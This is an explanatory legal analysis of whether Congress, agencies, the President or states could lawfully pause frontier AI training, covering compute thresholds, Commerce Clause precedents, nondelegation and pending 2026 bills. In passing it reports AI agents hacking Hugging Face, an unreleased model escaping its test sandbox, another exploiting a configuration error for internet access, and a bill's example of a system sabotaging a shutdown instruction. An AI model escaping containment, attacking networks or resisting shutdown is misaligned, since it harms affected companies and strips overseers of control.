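# The Legality of a US Government Moratorium on Training Large AI Models

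## What would a training moratorium be, and what decides whether it is lawful?

A moratorium on AI training is a legally binding, temporary ban on training AI models above a stated size or capability. Its supporters mostly have in mind frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. In the United States, Congress, a federal agency, the President or a state could issue such a ban, and its legality depends a good deal on which one does. No US court appears to have ruled on one, so any assessment of its legality has to rely on the text of the Constitution, statutes and court decisions about other activities.

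### Where the demand came from

The idea of a training moratorium reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause, publicly and verifiably, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to last at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree to it quickly, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter. Fortune pointed out that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. They also had not explained which government should act, or under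 what power.

The demand returned in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging a slower pace. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed with him, and that President Trump dismissed the calls two days later. The group Irreplaceable went further. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, it called a walkout for 20 October, and in early December it began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports on that campaign and on a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was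 developing "too fast".

People who agree about the danger of AI still disagree about whether to pause its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He wrote that it should resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it safely could.

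The two are legally more alike than they look. Amodei also wants Congress to let the authorities block the training of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safeguards, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Whether a regulator stops one training run or all of them affects the strength of a legal challenge, but it needs legal authority to do either.

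### What the ban would cover

A current AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, before anyone releases or uses the model. The developer feeds in text and other data, compares the model's predictions with the real data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. The developer may then publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an interface (an API). Running the finished model to answer a user is called inference.

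These are separate activities, so a government can forbid one and allow the others. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday describes a plan in which, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips suited to inference. People could keep using existing models while nobody trained new ones.

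*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the US might restrain dangerous AI, treats training, the release of weights and API access as three separate stages at which a government could require approval. It points to nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another licence to operate it. Many proposals that newspapers discuss alongside a "pause" concern only the later stages. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model, which happens after training is over.

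A moratorium could also target data centres. The bill summary *Section by Section* describes an Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Developers could still train new models in existing data centres, but the limit on capacity would slow training over the years. A developer's legal complaint would be about land, buildings and equipment.

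### Where the line would fall

The 2023 letter proposed pausing the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". That would be awkward as a legal rule, because nobody can measure a model's power before it is trained. Drafters therefore tend to use a compute threshold, a legal trigger stated as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

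A standard estimate makes the number easy to work out. Training data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model computes a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (a parameter is, near enough, one weight): one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much again, four operations per parameter. The total is six:

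operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 30 trillion tokens of training data (3 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

A moratorium with a threshold of 10^26 would forbid this run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same figure to trigger reporting to the government. The developer, or an official who knows the number of parameters and tokens, can calculate the total before training starts. The developer could avoid the ban by keeping the trillion parameters but training on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens, which would put the run below the threshold.

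Proposals from 2026 set the threshold ten times lower. Anthropic's framework would apply above 10^25 operations, but only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development also starts at 10^25 and would have an official adjust the figure every year. The run in the example uses eighteen times that many operations.

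The estimate is rough. In many recent models, only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and the formula should count only those. It also covers only pretraining, the long first stage on bulk data. Developers then put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards success, and a statute has to settle whether that computation counts towards the total. The House bill would forbid modifying and fine-tuning covered systems as well as training them, so a company could breach it by improving a model it already had. Compute is also only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, a developer can get the same performance from fewer operations, which is one reason to let someone revise the threshold.

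### Four ways to impose it

Congress could enact the ban by statute. The superintelligence bill would do this, and it was in committee in both chambers in November 2026. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 have not agreed on a text, although one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause on the agenda from the first day.

A federal agency could act by rule or by order. A rule sets a general standard for the future, such as "no one may begin a training run above 10^26 FLOP before July". An order determines a particular company's legal position. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have the commerce secretary act by order, suspending a company's AI development where it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors' decision to write that power into a bill suggests, but does not prove, that they doubt the secretary already has it.

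The President could sign an executive order imposing a moratorium. Executive orders are instructions to executive branch officials, and they bind a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. But the present administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, The Standard reports. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of the large developers signed an accord that relies on voluntary measures.

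A state legislature could forbid training within the state's borders. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress on technology laws in general, after elections that gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more states. They do not report any state bill to pause training.

### Why the voluntary pauses of 2026 are different

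Developers have already stopped training several times without any of this. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the company tests it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

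Anthropic, by contrast, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, while smaller internal research continued. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios reporter Lotz (2026) writes that, according to Amodei, no security incident caused the delay and the company would extend it if necessary.

None of these decisions needed legal authority, because the Constitution restrains governments, and a company that leaves its own chips idle exercises no power over anyone else. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company can define a pause around its existing teams and projects, which makes it much easier than a coordinated one, and can start again if nobody follows. Under a moratorium, one definition covers every developer, including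 those who think it foolish, and the government decides when the pause ends. Under the House bill, people who recklessly breached certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The distinction is not always clear, because officials sometimes get "voluntary" compliance by threatening those who refuse. Courts consider the threat rather than the label. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated a Rhode Island commission's warnings to book distributors as state censorship, although the commission could not itself punish anyone. A developer that paused under similar pressure might have a legal claim, at least if training counts as protected speech. Nothing in the accounts of the 2026 pauses suggests such pressure.

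### What a court would ask

Suppose an act of Congress, an agency rule, a presidential order and a state law each use the same words to ban training any model above 10^26 FLOP for six months, and a developer challenges all four in court. In each case, the court must decide whether that government has the power to impose the ban, whether the body that acted was given that power, and whether the ban infringes a right or was adopted without a required procedure.

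The federal government has only the powers listed in the Constitution, called enumerated powers. Most of Congress's powers are in Article I, Section 8, including the powers to tax, to maintain armed forces and, most important for AI, to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations (the Commerce Clause). There is no general federal power to prevent danger, so government lawyers would have to tie a moratorium to a listed power, however alarming the evidence about AI.

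A state, unlike Congress, does not need a specific grant of power in the Constitution to forbid a dangerous activity. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not delegate to the federal government, and state legislatures have a general authority, called the police power, to legislate for health, safety and welfare. But Article VI makes valid federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace a state's ban, an effect known as preemption. Congress decides how far preemption goes. It can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Amodei wants the federal rules to be mainly a floor, and as of December 2026 the lawmakers AP followed had not agreed on the point. Even where Congress has not legislated, courts read the Commerce Clause as barring states from discriminating against interstate commerce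 or unduly burdening it.

A government may have a power that a particular official within it lacks. Congress needs no one's permission to legislate within the powers the Constitution lists for it. An agency has only the powers Congress has given it by statute, and a court will read the statute to decide whether it authorises a training ban. The President also needs a statute, except when using powers the Constitution gives the office directly. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. The Court did not have to decide whether Congress could have ordered the seizure. For AI, Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need new legislation before they could run an approval scheme. If they are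 right, an agency could not lawfully impose a training ban under existing statutes, even if Congress could enact the same ban itself.

All four bodies must respect constitutional rights. A developer could argue that training is a form of speech under the First Amendment, that the ban takes its property without compensation, or that the government owed it a hearing. The agency faces the most procedural requirements. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and give reasons for the final version, but these requirements don't apply to an act of Congress.

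Courts generally avoid a constitutional question when a narrower ground will decide the case, so a court that found no statutory authority for an agency's pause would probably stop there without deciding the First Amendment question. The reason the government loses also determines what it can do next. An agency that skipped a procedure can follow it and try again, and Congress can supply a missing statutory power. But if a court held that training above the threshold was protected speech and that the ban failed the test for laws restricting such speech, having another government body issue the same ban would not save it.

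## Does Congress have the power to pause AI training?

Congress almost certainly has the power to stop a commercial developer from training an AI model, and probably also a university that trains one only for its own use. This power comes mainly from the Commerce Clause, together with the Article I clause that lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers. People who study AI regulation have not worried much about whether Congress has this power. When Mark and Scher looked for grounds on which developers might sue, they examined free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, but not the Commerce Clause.

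Two hypothetical developers help show why the extent of the power still matters. One is a company that trains a model in data centres in Texas and Ohio and sells access to it nationwide. The other is a university that trains a model for research on its own machines in one state and never sells or shares it. Suppose Congress bars both for six months from starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

### What Congress may regulate as commerce

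In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court set out the modern test for what Congress may regulate under its commerce power. The test has three categories: the channels of interstate commerce, such as roads and airways; its instrumentalities, such as aircraft, along with the people and goods moving in it; and activities that substantially affect it. A law needs to fit only one of these categories.

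The company's training run may use a channel of interstate commerce. If the company splits the run between Texas and Ohio, the two sites have to exchange weight updates over a network throughout the run, and federal appeals courts treat the internet as a channel of interstate commerce. But a company can avoid this exchange by putting all its chips at one site.

The Supreme Court said in *Lopez* that Congress may also protect the instrumentalities of commerce "even though the threat may come only from intrastate activities". It has upheld safety rules for railway vehicles used only within one state. Government lawyers could compare AI models to these vehicles and cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that models can damage computer networks. But a training run does not normally damage anything, so a judge may think the danger too remote.

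That leaves activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, and most of the argument would be about these. One person's activity can qualify even if its effect is tiny, because courts consider the combined effect of everyone who does the same thing, which lawyers call aggregation. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), an Ohio farmer with a federal allotment of 11.1 acres of wheat sowed 23, and the government penalized him $117.11 for the 239 bushels grown on the extra land. Filburn argued that Congress could not regulate wheat that he grew for use on his own farm. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy any, and if many farmers do the same, they weaken the demand that Congress was trying to support.

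The Supreme Court limited aggregation in *Lopez*, where it struck down, by five votes to four, a federal law that made it a crime to have a gun in or near a school. The government argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and discourages travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and become less productive workers. The Court rejected this because the same reasoning would allow Congress to regulate anything, including marriage and divorce. Having a gun near a school was not an economic activity, the ban was not part of a wider regulation of economic activity, and prosecutors did not have to prove any connection with interstate commerce.

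Congress had done more to prepare for the law at issue in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), making findings about the economic cost of violence against women before it gave victims a right to sue their attackers in federal court. The Supreme Court struck down that right anyway. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court explained that the law in *Morrison*, like the one in *Lopez*, had not regulated economic activity.

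In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices recognized another limit on the commerce power, concluding that it did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance, although the Court upheld the requirement as a tax. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the power to regulate commerce requires some existing activity to regulate, and that not buying insurance is not an activity. This reasoning is little help to a developer challenging a moratorium, because a moratorium prohibits an activity. It could matter for other parts of the same statute, such as a requirement that companies that had never trained a model pay for safety research.

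### Is training itself commerce?

The company's best argument is that training happens before any commerce does. During a training run, chips perform calculations in a data center, and nobody buys, sells or ships the model. If the model turns out badly, it may never be sold. On this view, Congress can regulate the sale of access to a finished model, but only the states can regulate its training.

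The Supreme Court once took a very similar position in *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895). It held that federal antitrust law did not reach a combination that controlled about 98% of the country's sugar refining, because manufacture comes before commerce and is not part of it. Justice Thomas still holds a similar view. In his dissent in *Raich*, he argued that the Commerce Clause originally covered trade across state lines and did not extend to growing or making things at home.

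But the Court gave up the distinction between manufacture and commerce in the late 1930s and early 1940s. It upheld federal labour law at a steel company in 1937 and federal wage rules for factories in 1941. In *Wickard*, it said that federal power does not depend on whether an activity counts as "production", "consumption" or "marketing". Courts now look at the activity's economic effects. The company buys chips and electricity on a huge scale to make a product for a national market, so stopping the run would clearly change what it buys and what it can sell. To win, it would have to persuade the Court to abandon nearly ninety years of precedent, on which much of federal labour and environmental law depends.

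Government lawyers should base their case on this market, even if Congress acted out of fear of a catastrophe. If they argued that Congress can ban whatever might lead to an AI disaster because a disaster would wreck the economy, they would be repeating the argument that failed in *Lopez*. They don't need that argument, because once an activity is within the commerce power, Congress can regulate it for reasons that have little to do with trade. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), the Court upheld a ban on racial discrimination by hotels even though Congress was also trying to correct a moral wrong.

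### The university that keeps its model

The university is a harder case because it sells nothing. It trains the model for research, on machines in one state, and keeps the weights private afterward. Its lawyers could argue that this is no more an economic activity than possessing a gun near a school.

The closest precedent is *Raich*. Diane Monson grew six marijuana plants at home in California for her own medical use, and Angel Raich got hers free from two caregivers. State law allowed this, but federal law did not, and federal agents destroyed Monson's plants. The two women did not dispute that the federal drug law was valid in general, but argued that Congress could not apply it to marijuana that nobody sold and that never left the state.

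They lost by six votes to three. The Supreme Court took "economic" to cover the production, distribution and consumption of commodities, so growing marijuana was economic even if nobody paid for it. Some home-grown marijuana would probably enter the interstate market, and officers could not easily distinguish it from marijuana grown elsewhere. Congress could therefore think that an exemption would leave "a gaping hole" in the law. The Court had to decide only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking this, not whether it was right. The Court also refused to exempt individual users from a class of activity that Congress had the power to regulate.

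Much of this reasoning applies to the university. Its model could leak, and a leak would be much worse than one from Monson's garden, because six plants can supply only a few people, while anyone with a copy of the model's weights can make copies for everyone else. A university that trains its own model also has less need to buy access to another, just as Filburn had less need to buy wheat. If Congress exempted research, a company could pay a university to do the training run and then use what the university learned.

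The comparison is weaker in two places. Wheat and marijuana are fungible, meaning that one farmer's crop will do as well as another's, and this may not be true of a model built for an unusual research project. Aggregation also works best when many people do the same thing, and few universities could do a run this large. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations would take

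10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

To finish in 90 days, the university would need about 32,000 chips. If a court counted only the universities that could afford this, their combined effect on the market might be close to zero. The government would reply that the relevant class is everyone who trains above the threshold, including companies, and that under *Raich* judges may not exclude its harmless members. That reply would probably succeed in the lower courts, which must follow *Raich*.

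### How drafting could help

A bare six-month ban on training would look more like the law in *Lopez*, a short criminal ban on one thing, than the drug law in *Raich*, a long statute with licences, production quotas and record-keeping rules. Mark Pittman, a federal judge in Texas, relied on this kind of difference in 2024 when he ruled against a federal ban on home distilling. According to Reuters' *US ban on at-home distilling is unconstitutional, Texas judge rules*, he found that the ban did not further a comprehensive regulation of the interstate market, because Congress had left many aspects of the alcohol industry alone.

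Congress could reduce this risk by putting the pause in a statute that also regulates the sale of chips, the release of weights and access to finished models. Justice Scalia, concurring in the judgment in *Raich*, wrote that Congress could regulate even noneconomic local activity when necessary to make a wider regulation of interstate commerce effective. On his reasoning, the university could lose even if the court accepted that academic research is not economic.

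Congress could also add a jurisdictional clause, which makes a connection with interstate commerce part of the offence. The statute might forbid a training run only if it "uses equipment that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce". Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so nearly every large run in the United States would be covered, including the university's. Congress fixed the school gun law this way in 1996, by requiring that the gun have moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, and appeals courts have upheld the new version.

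The clause would require the government to prove one more fact in each case, but a shipping record would usually be enough. A more serious worry is that the clause hardly limits anything, since almost every manufactured object has crossed a state line at some point. Justice Thomas made this objection in 2011, when the Court declined to hear a challenge to a federal ban on body armour for people convicted of violent felonies. Most of his colleagues have not adopted it.

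Congressional findings are also worth including. The Supreme Court said in *Lopez* that Congress does not normally have to make findings, but that they can help judges see an effect on commerce that is not obvious. Findings for a training ban might describe how companies buy chips and sell access across state lines, how easily weights can leak, and why a research exemption would be hard to police. *Morrison* suggests that findings about the cost of a disaster would add much less.

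### Could the Supreme Court narrow *Raich*?

The Court has a chance to do so in 2027, though it may well not take it. In April 2026, two federal appeals courts issued conflicting rulings on the 1868 ban on home distilling within eleven days of each other. The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban as a way of preventing tax evasion, while the Fifth Circuit held that it went beyond the power to tax. In October the Supreme Court agreed to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, according to AP's *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits*.

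John Ream, the brewpub owner who lost in the Sixth Circuit, had asked the Court for more than that. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Alt, Grossman and Shapiro (2026), ask it to overrule *Raich*, or at least to say that the commerce power does not extend to "local, noncommercial conduct". They complain that the definition of "economic" in *Raich*, which the majority took from a 1966 dictionary, covers nearly everything people do. They also want judges to demand evidence of an effect on interstate commerce. They point out that in *Wickard* the Court had a detailed summary of the wheat market that both sides had agreed on, and that the quota exempted small farms.

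The Court can decide the distilling dispute without answering any of this. The Fifth Circuit did not consider the Commerce Clause, as the law professor Somin noted in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries* (2026). The government had dropped that argument there, and AP reports that it urged the justices to avoid the question. The justices are holding Ream's petition until they decide the Fifth Circuit case, according to Townhall's *The Supreme Court Will Review Reconstruction-Era Ban on Home Distilleries* (2026). Oral argument is likely in early 2027 and a decision in late June or early July, according to Legal 500's *Supreme Court To Review Constitutionality Of Federal Home-Distilling Ban* (2026).

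Even a decision about taxation could affect the university. The government defends the distilling ban as a "necessary and proper" means of collecting a tax, and *Raich* also relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause to connect local marijuana with the interstate market. If the Court began requiring a closer fit between a ban and the power behind it, the government would need better evidence that a pause on commercial training would fail unless universities stopped too. The company would gain very little, because its training is commercial under almost any definition.

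### Foreign trade, federal money and treaties

Congress could also use its power over foreign commerce to support a pause. This power is at least as broad as its power over interstate commerce, and the Court has suggested that it is broader. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), the Court upheld a law that kept low-quality tea out of the country and said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Congress could similarly stop imports of chips for large training runs. This would slow developers over time, but they could keep training with the chips they already had.

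Congress can also attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the spending, and not coercive. In *NFIB*, the Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all of their existing Medicaid funding, which typically came to more than 10% of a state's budget.

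Conditions on grants to universities would be more useful for the pause. Congress could fund research computing on the condition that the university not train models above the threshold, and a university that depends on such grants would probably comply. A company that takes no federal money could ignore the condition. Congress would also have to be careful about conditions that restrict speech outside the funded programme.

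A treaty to pause training could give Congress authority over the university even if the commerce power did not. Lifland's proposal for a negotiated slowdown with China could lead to such a treaty, which two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Court upheld a federal law that protected migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, because Congress can pass laws that are necessary and proper for carrying out a valid treaty. Lower courts had struck down an earlier law of this kind, passed without a treaty, as beyond Congress's powers.

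The *Holland* precedent is less secure than it was. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on things her husband's lover would touch, causing a minor burn. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime, so they did not have to reconsider *Holland*. The other three would have held that Congress had no power to apply the law to her. Congress should therefore state explicitly that a law carrying out an AI treaty covers noncommercial training within a single state. The law would still be subject to the Bill of Rights, which a treaty cannot override.

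### Who would enforce the pause?

Congress could not order state officials to enforce a pause. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a provision that required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Congress can regulate gun buyers and sellers directly, but it cannot require state officers to enforce those rules. For the same reason, it could not require state police to inspect data centres or state utility regulators to report which ones were using suspicious amounts of electricity.

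*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the same rule to state legislatures. Congress had forbidden most states to authorise sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court held that Congress could ban sports betting itself, but could not tell a state what laws to pass or keep. If Texas passed a law declaring training legal, Congress could not make Texas repeal it. But developers in Texas would still be breaking federal law if they trained above the threshold, much as marijuana growers do in states that have legalised the drug.

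The federal government would therefore need its own inspectors, or would have to pay willing states to help. This is probably less of a problem for AI than for marijuana, which people can grow at home. A training run of 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity, so only a limited number of sites could host one.

A state university could not use these cases to exempt itself from a general pause either. The Court said in *Murphy* that the rule does not apply when Congress regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in, and treats them alike.

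## How much can Congress leave to an agency, and what do the current bills do?

Even with ample power over AI training, Congress could write a pause that fails in court. A statute that lets an official decide what to forbid without any guidance may give away lawmaking power that the Constitution reserves to Congress. A criminal statute violates due process if it is so vague that developers have to guess what it forbids. A pause defined by a compute threshold should survive both objections, but a ban on "superintelligence" may be too vague as its sponsors have defined the term so far.

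Five bills in the current Congress would restrict frontier AI, but only two could stop a training run. The others deal with releasing models, running finished systems, or building data centres.

### Bills that could stop training

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence bill (H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of "advanced" AI, which starts at 10^25 operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release, according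 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

This pause has no end date. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, which would prolong the pause. A president who wanted to end the pause could have the department issue minimal rules quickly. If Congress wants the pause to be temporary, writing in a deadline would be safer.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors with members of both parties, contains no general pause. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, reports that the commerce secretary's emergency orders could restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The "catastrophic risk" that justifies an order is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill's threshold is 10^26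 operations, counting both the original training and major updates. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the Sanders-Casar pause but outside the FRONTIER Act.

PRIA's summary defines a frontier model as one "trained with" that much computation. If the statute uses the same words, a developer halfway through a training run could argue that the model is not yet a frontier model, so the secretary has nothing to suspend. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids a similar problem by counting the computing power a developer intends to use.

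### Bills that leave training alone

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop inference, cut off users or shut a system down. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

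The bill's list of possible orders is not exhaustive, so a secretary might try to stop further training as well. That would be a stretch, because the listed actions all concern finished systems, and the bill applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it to itself might not be covered.

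The bill also excludes incidents that happen during red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured tests. If a model escaped from a test, as an unreleased OpenAI model did in 2026, lawyers would dispute whether the exclusion applied. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended once the model got out.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, would make developers take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Its duties would apply before training starts, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. The secretary of energy could demand code, training data and weights. But a developer that handed all this over could keep training, whatever the tests found. It could apparently release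 the model too, since the bill requires developers to take part but does not require their models to pass.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, is another Sanders bill. It would ban building or upgrading sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. An existing 20-megawatt site could still power about 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 200 days. The bill addresses training directly only in its export rules, which would bar sales of chips for large-scale training to countries without comparable laws.

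Only Congress could end the construction ban. It would have to pass laws on subjects ranging from the safety review of AI products to household electricity bills, and one of those laws would have to state that the moratorium was over. A later Congress could ignore these requirements, because no Congress can stop its successors from repealing a statute.

| Bill | What it could stop | Who acts, and when | For how long | Main penalties |
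|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Development of advanced AI, including training; superintelligence permanently | Congress, on enactment | Until a new department has staff and rules | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Development, release or internal use of a frontier model | Commerce secretary, on an imminent catastrophic risk | About 45 days provisionally; final orders up to 90 days, renewable | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $10 million per violation per day |
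| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Running systems | Homeland security secretary, after a covered incident | No stated limit | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Release | Automatic, if a developer stays out of federal testing | Until it takes part; the programme ends after seven years | At least $1 million a day |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Construction and upgrades | Congress, on enactment | Until Congress passes the listed laws and ends it | None stated |

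The first bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe its penalties in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* and compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" is an informal name for ending a company's legal existence. The bill could also bar individual employees from the industry for ten years, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

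None of the five bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. After the November elections, the superintelligence bill was still in committee in both chambers. Wilkins wrote on 11 November that it was gaining support, but that moderate Democrats might not back it. PRIA lists the FRONTIER Act as introduced and records no roll-call vote on it. By 19 October, the Kill Switch bill had reached committee and had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the latest action on Hawley's bill as its referral to the Senate commerce committee in September 2025. The data centre bill went to the same committee in March 2026.

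The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January, when Democrats take over Congress, and fix the drafting at the same time. The bills would then need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development.

### Can an official decide what counts as "advanced"?

The superintelligence bill would let the secretary of the new department change the definition of advanced AI as the technology improves. Wilkins describes this as "total authority" to define the term. If that were literally true, one official could decide which companies had to stop work, and developers would sue under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over the "all legislative Powers" that Article I gives it.

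Congress may leave a great deal to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). In that case, Congress had set import duties and let the President raise or lower them by up to half to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. When the duty on barium dioxide rose from four cents a pound to six, an importer argued that only Congress could set a tax. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen the policy and left the President only to work out the rate that would carry it out.

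The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking an intelligible principle in only one year, 1935. The statute in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state limits. Breaking the ban was a crime, but Congress had not told the President when to impose it. Since then the Court has upheld some very broad instructions. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it let Congress tell the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health".

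Several justices would like a stricter rule, and they came close to getting one in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register and left the attorney general to specify how this applied to people convicted before the law existed. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read the statute as telling the attorney general to register all of them as soon as feasible, which left him little choice. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider the doctrine. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two others, would let Congress leave officials to find facts and "fill up the details", but not to make the main policy choices.

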